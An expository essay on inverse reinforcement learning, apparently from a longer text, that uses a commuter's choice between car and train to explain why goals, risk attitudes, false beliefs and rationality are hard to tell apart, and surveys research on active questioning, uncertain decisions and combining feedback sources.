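An observer can learn more about why the commuter drives by changing her journey than by watching another hundred ordinary mornings. Suppose the city first makes the drive take exactly 42 minutes every day. Later it restores the old traffic and posts the true odds of a jam on a sign, which the commuter reads and believes.

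| Account of the commuter | Today | Drive always takes 42 minutes | She learns the true odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys driving | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Likes risk | 70% | 43% | 70% |
| Believes that jams happen on 10% of mornings | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| Wants long journeys, dislikes driving and tends to pick the worse option | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The observer can use the fixed drive to learn quickly whether she enjoys driving. If she likes risk instead, about thirty mornings will typically put the odds against enjoyment at 100 to 1. But distinguishing 43% from 40% with the same confidence would take over 2,000 mornings, so the observer needs the sign to separate a taste for risk from a false belief.

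A real commuter may get a little pleasure from driving, like risk slightly and be wrong about jams. Together with β, these make four unknowns, but the table gives only three numbers per person. Delaying the train by five minutes provides a fourth number, which reveals β because the delay raises her log-odds of driving by 5β. The share of mornings she drives rises to 79% if β is 0.1 and to 87% if β is 0.212. Once β is known, the observer can work out her pleasure in driving from the fixed drive, her attitude to risk from the sign and her original belief about jams from today's figure.

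This calculation assumes that she dislikes spending an extra minute on the train. This assumption rules out the sign-flipped account in the last row, which no test can distinguish from the enthusiast one.

### Environments that the observer chooses

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) worked out how few experiments an observer would need to infer a demonstrator's reward if the observer had complete control over where each action leads. They assumed that the reward depends only on the state. The observer first pairs up the states and lets the demonstrator either stay in one or move to its partner. One environment can hold many pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst state.

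In every other state, the demonstrator then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best state and the worst. The observer adjusts the odds, halving the range each time, until the demonstrator is nearly indifferent. With 1,000 states, about 27 experiments are enough to estimate every reward to within 1% of the difference between the worst and best rewards.

Few observers have that much control, so Amin and Singh also consider one who can only build walls in a maze. If a mouse always takes the shortest path to one corner, the observer can't tell whether it also likes a spot along the way. Lengthening the path to the corner shows how many extra steps the mouse will walk before it settles for the nearer spot. In simulations on a grid of 100 squares, one square was worth 10 and five were worth 1. On average, the best method that used a single maze misjudged at least one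 square by more than 5.

All of this assumes that the demonstrator chooses optimally and is indifferent to risk. Suppose the observer offers the commuter a 40-minute train or a gamble between trips of 30 and 90 minutes. If she cares only about average time, she accepts the gamble until the chance of the long trip reaches 17%. The risk-seeker with λ = 0.05 accepts it up to 41%. An observer who assumed she was indifferent to risk would wrongly conclude that she dislikes trains and finds 40 minutes on one as bad as 55 minutes of ordinary travel.

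Villin and colleagues study the more common case where the observer has a fixed list of environments and demonstrations are hard to obtain. Their method first tries each environment in turn to roughly estimate the reward. It then repeatedly chooses the environment where the demonstrator's behaviour would reveal most about the parts of the reward that remain uncertain. On a list of 100 random mazes, the method worked even better without the first stage. When every environment on a list gave the same information, choosing between them brought no benefit.

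The method often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal. A Boltzmann demonstrator wanders at random in such a maze, which shows that the squares within reach are all worth the same. That inference is sound if the observer knows how the demonstrator plans, but a person might also wander because she is lost or has given up.

### Questions about risk

A lead car can learn about the driver behind it by braking. In the driving games described earlier, the lead car changed speed at random. In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) let the program choose these disturbances instead. Each demonstration cuts away part of the set of possible probability distributions. For each disturbance it could choose, the program predicts where the next cut might fall, and it favours disturbances that lead to cuts unlike the earlier ones. In one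 example, it removed a region at step 8 that random disturbances had not reached by step 47.

In the simplest version of this method, the observer already knows the person's cost function, and so can measure their attitude to risk without having to separate it from their goal. As in the earlier driving studies, the observer can't distinguish a dislike of risk from a false belief about how often the lead car brakes.

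Cheng and colleagues try to infer a person's costs and attitude to risk together, along with the discount factor in longer tasks. Their observer starts with a finite list of candidates, each specifying all of these quantities. The observer sets the odds in each question and sees which option the person picks. For each candidate, the observer calculates how much the person would have lost by that choice if the candidate were true, and gives less weight to candidates that imply a large loss. The observer can eventually identify the right candidate even with random questions, but did so much faster in simulations with well-chosen ones. The intended use is in automated investment advisers, which already use questionnaires to find out how much risk a client will accept.

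Their proof requires that the true account is on the list and that the client answers optimally. She must also accept the stated odds, which keeps false beliefs out of her answers but not out of her other choices. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) also caution that people may judge a gamble differently when they read about it than when they experience it, a difference known as the description–experience gap. The commuter has driven to work hundreds of times, but an on-screen question about a 20% chance of a 90-minute trip may not bring those drives to mind.

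### Decisions that could go either way

Laidlaw and Russell prefer to watch people make real decisions, and they show that hard decisions reveal more than easy ones. Nobody would quarantine a traveller who tested negative on a perfectly accurate test, so we can't learn from that decision how anyone weighs freedom against public health. People who weigh them differently would disagree about whether to quarantine a traveller with some symptoms and no test.

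The commuter's version of this problem is a daily forecast that gives the probability q of a jam. Let e be her pleasure in driving, in minutes. If she takes the train and the road is clear, she loses 10 + e minutes compared with driving. If she drives into a jam, she loses 50 − e compared with the train. The train is the better choice when (1 − q)(10 + e) is less than q(50 − e), which simplifies to

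q > c, where c = (10 + e)/60

If the forecast were always 0% or 100%, she would behave the same way whether e was 0 or 49. With varied forecasts, the observer can see the forecast at which she switches, which is 17% if she cares only about time and 34% if her pleasure in driving is worth 10.5 minutes.

Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number of decisions needed is proportional to 1/(pε), where ε is the precision the observer wants for c and p is the density of cases near the person's threshold. Measuring the commuter's pleasure to the nearest minute requires an ε of 1/60. That takes about sixty mornings if the forecasts are spread evenly, and ten times as many if forecasts near her threshold are a tenth as common.

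They also allow for people who use the best rule they can while ignoring some of the evidence. A doctor deciding whether to treat someone for a heart attack might overlook part of the patient's history. If the observer knows what the doctor overlooks, the observer can still recover exactly how the doctor trades off the two kinds of error. Under a further condition on the possible rules, the observer can recover this trade-off even without knowing what the doctor overlooks, and so can infer a goal and a systematic error together.

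However, the doctor and the observer must both know the true probabilities. If the commuter thinks that jams are half as likely as the forecast says, she switches at 33%, as if the pleasure of driving were worth ten minutes to her. The risk-seeker switches at 41%, as if it were worth fifteen. Uncertain decisions measure the threshold very well, but the observer still has to work out whether enjoyment, a mistaken belief or risk-seeking explains it.

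Laidlaw and Russell rule out the sign-flipped account by assuming that a correct decision is always better for the person than an incorrect one. This is a very mild assumption about what the person wants. For the commuter, it means that she is better off driving when the road is clear and taking the train when it is jammed.

### Several people with one goal

If several people want the same thing, differences in their choices can show who is better at getting it. Suppose a colleague makes the same journey as the commuter, with the same rewards, and drives on 85% of mornings. Under the Boltzmann formula, each woman's log-odds of driving are her β times the same difference in value. The log-odds are 1.73 for the colleague and 0.85 for the commuter, so the colleague's β is about twice as high.

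The comparison gives only the women's relative skill. To find either woman's β, the observer still needs a choice where the difference in value is known, such as the delayed train. A third colleague who drives on 30% of mornings would need a negative β if she had the same goal as the others, but it seems far more likely that her goal is different. An observer who rejects the negative β has again assumed that people are mostly competent.

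This approach depends on the assumption that people share a goal. That assumption is more plausible for ten people told to land the same simulated spacecraft than for ten commuters, who have different tastes and may have children to drop off. Shared mistakes are also a problem. If the commuters all get their traffic news from the same over-optimistic radio station, their false belief will look like something they all want.

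### Several kinds of feedback from one person

The observer can also compare what one person does with how she answers questions or corrects a machine. People are probably more careful in some of these than in others, so each kind of feedback needs its own β. Suppose the car is worth 8.5 minutes more to the commuter than the train. On the way to work she is half asleep and her β is 0.1, so she takes the car the usual 70% of the time. When an app asks which she prefers, she says "car" 92% of the time, which implies a β of 0.29. An observer who used 0.1 for both would infer a difference of 8.5 minutes from her journeys and 24 minutes from her answers.

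Overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose she taps "train" by mistake, and the observer is comparing the true account with one in which the train is worth 8.5 minutes more than the car. With the correct β of 0.29, that tap favours the wrong account by about 12 to 1. With a β of 1, the ratio is about 5,000 to 1, and it might take dozens of mornings without a mistake to undo the error. With a β of 0.05, the ratio is only 1.5 to 1, so the observer learns slowly but isn't badly misled.

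A person's care can vary within a single task as well. In Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, someone teaches a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee, keeps it well clear of a laptop and pays little attention to how close it comes to people. The model gives each feature l of the movement its own β:

P(choose A over B) ∝ exp( Σₗ βₗ wₗ φₗ(A) )

Here φₗ(A) is the amount of feature l in movement A and wₗ is how much the person cares about it. The robot works out which features the teacher neglected from how the features vary across the demonstrations. It discards what it had inferred about those features, then shows the teacher pairs of movements that differ in them. It also tells the teacher what it is unsure about, so the teacher knows what to look at.

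In simulations, this beat a standard way of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. In a study with real users, discarding the unreliable inferences and explaining the questions each improved the inferred reward, and doing both improved it more.

Merker and colleagues set the values of β in advance rather than estimating them from the answers. If the robot has asked the teacher to focus on distance from people, β is zero for every other feature. More importantly, β and w appear only as a product, so a teacher who forgot about a feature looks just like one who doesn't care about it. To tell them apart, the method relies partly on asking a language model which features are irrelevant to the task. The language model predicts that people care about hot coffee near their arms but not about a nearby apple. That is probably right, but it is a judgement about what people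 want that doesn't come from the demonstrations.

### When words and actions disagree

Asking the commuter what she wants may not reveal her goal, because what people say can mislead too. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation, in which case an observer who trusts her actions is wrong. Or she may have mentioned the toast to impress her friends, in which case the mistake is to trust her words.

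Bayes' rule normally combines two sources by multiplying their likelihoods. When the sources conflict because one model is wrong, every candidate reward fits at least one of them badly, and the result can be meaningless. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the observer to become less certain instead. In another of their examples, Alice tells an assistant that she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually picked cheap ones. The options are nine hours for $1, five hours for $2, two hours for $6 and one hour for $9. Giving equal weight to her words and her habits would select the five-hour flight, which neither source supports. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the assistant to consider every trade-off between the two, so that any of the four flights could still be right, and to check with her before booking.

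This protects Alice when the sources disagree, but not when they share the same mistake. The commuter who wrongly believes that jams are rare will say she drives to save time, and her behaviour will seem to confirm that driving serves her well.

Answering questions is also behaviour. The commuter chooses what to say, and she may want to look sensible or end the conversation, so an observer needs a model of how she answers as well as how she travels. The sign-flipped account can also explain her answers by supposing that she wants long journeys and reliably says the opposite of what she wants. The observer can learn from her words only by assuming that they are roughly true.

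People's views of their own mistakes have the same weakness. Suppose an observer shows the commuter her travel records. If she is annoyed to find that the car is slower, driving was a mistake, and if she shrugs, she probably likes driving. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change with the order of the questions (Schuman and Ludwig, 1983) and that people are partly blind to their own biases (Scopelliti and colleagues, 2015). They conclude that we can't simply adopt a person's assessment of her own rationality, since it depends on her history and on how someone phrased the question. The observer could reasonably count only what she says after calm reflection with the facts in front of her, but that rule would still be the observer's choice.

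### Assuming that people are competent

Many methods, including Shah and colleagues' second algorithm, assume that people are close to optimal. But "close" can mean different things, and the commuter's case shows that what the observer infers depends heavily on which meaning they choose.

| Account of the commuter | Mornings on which she takes the better option | Average loss per morning |
|---|---|---|
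| Enjoys driving by the equivalent of 10.5 minutes | 70% | 2.6 minutes |
| Likes risk | 70% | 1.7 minutes |
| Believes that jams happen on 10% of mornings | 30% | 1.4 minutes |
| Wants long journeys, dislikes driving and tends to pick the worse option | 30% | 6.0 minutes |

The woman with the false belief is one of the two least competent of the four if being close to optimal means usually choosing the better option, but the most competent if it means losing little. Both measures count against the sign-flipped account, but neither is a reliable way to choose among the rest. An observer who looked only for the smallest loss would conclude that she never makes a mistake.

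Resource rationality, the view that many errors save effort, also makes the sign-flipped woman implausible, because finding the worst option takes as much thought as finding the best. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this view could in theory explain many biases as efficient uses of computation in some environments, perhaps those in which people evolved, but they think working this out in practice is extremely difficult. They also object that the view assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they consider certainly false.

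An observer can instead assume part of the goal. Almost nobody, we can safely assume, wants to crash a car or miss a flight, and the assumption that the commuter dislikes jams was enough to rule out the sign-flipped account. Such assumptions are persuasive because they are modest, but that also means they leave much of the goal unknown. The commuter may dislike jams and still enjoy driving, for example. Even safe assumptions are sometimes wrong. Someone who reads on the train may be pleased when it is five minutes late, and an observer who measured her β by assuming she disliked the delay would get the sign wrong.

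In their work on behavioural welfare economics, Bernheim and Rangel try to judge what is better for people without modelling how they plan. Under their rule, the car is better for the commuter only if she never takes the train when she could drive. The analyst may set aside choices made under a misunderstanding. The rule is cautious, but it often cannot rank the options. The commuter uses both the car and the train, before and after she learns the true odds, so the rule ranks neither above the other. Someone also has to answer the original question of which choices rest on a misunderstanding.

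### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest using evidence about how an agent makes its decisions, rather than only its behaviour. In their poker example, Alice calls Bob's bet either because she wants his money or because she wants him to win. They write a short program for each case. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from how confidently Bob is playing and calls if it is below a half. Both programs call in this hand, but anyone who reads them can see that the first is designed to win money for Alice and the second to help Bob win.

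Reading the program can therefore separate goals from beliefs where observing the action can't, but only if the reader can trust the labels. Nothing in the program guarantees that a variable called "chance of winning" represents Alice's chance of winning. The commuter is harder to interpret, because nobody has labelled the parts of her brain. A neuroscientist might find activity that rises whenever she is about to drive. To call it anticipated pleasure rather than habit or dread, the neuroscientist would need to know what such activity means in other people, and would have learned that partly from what those people did and said.
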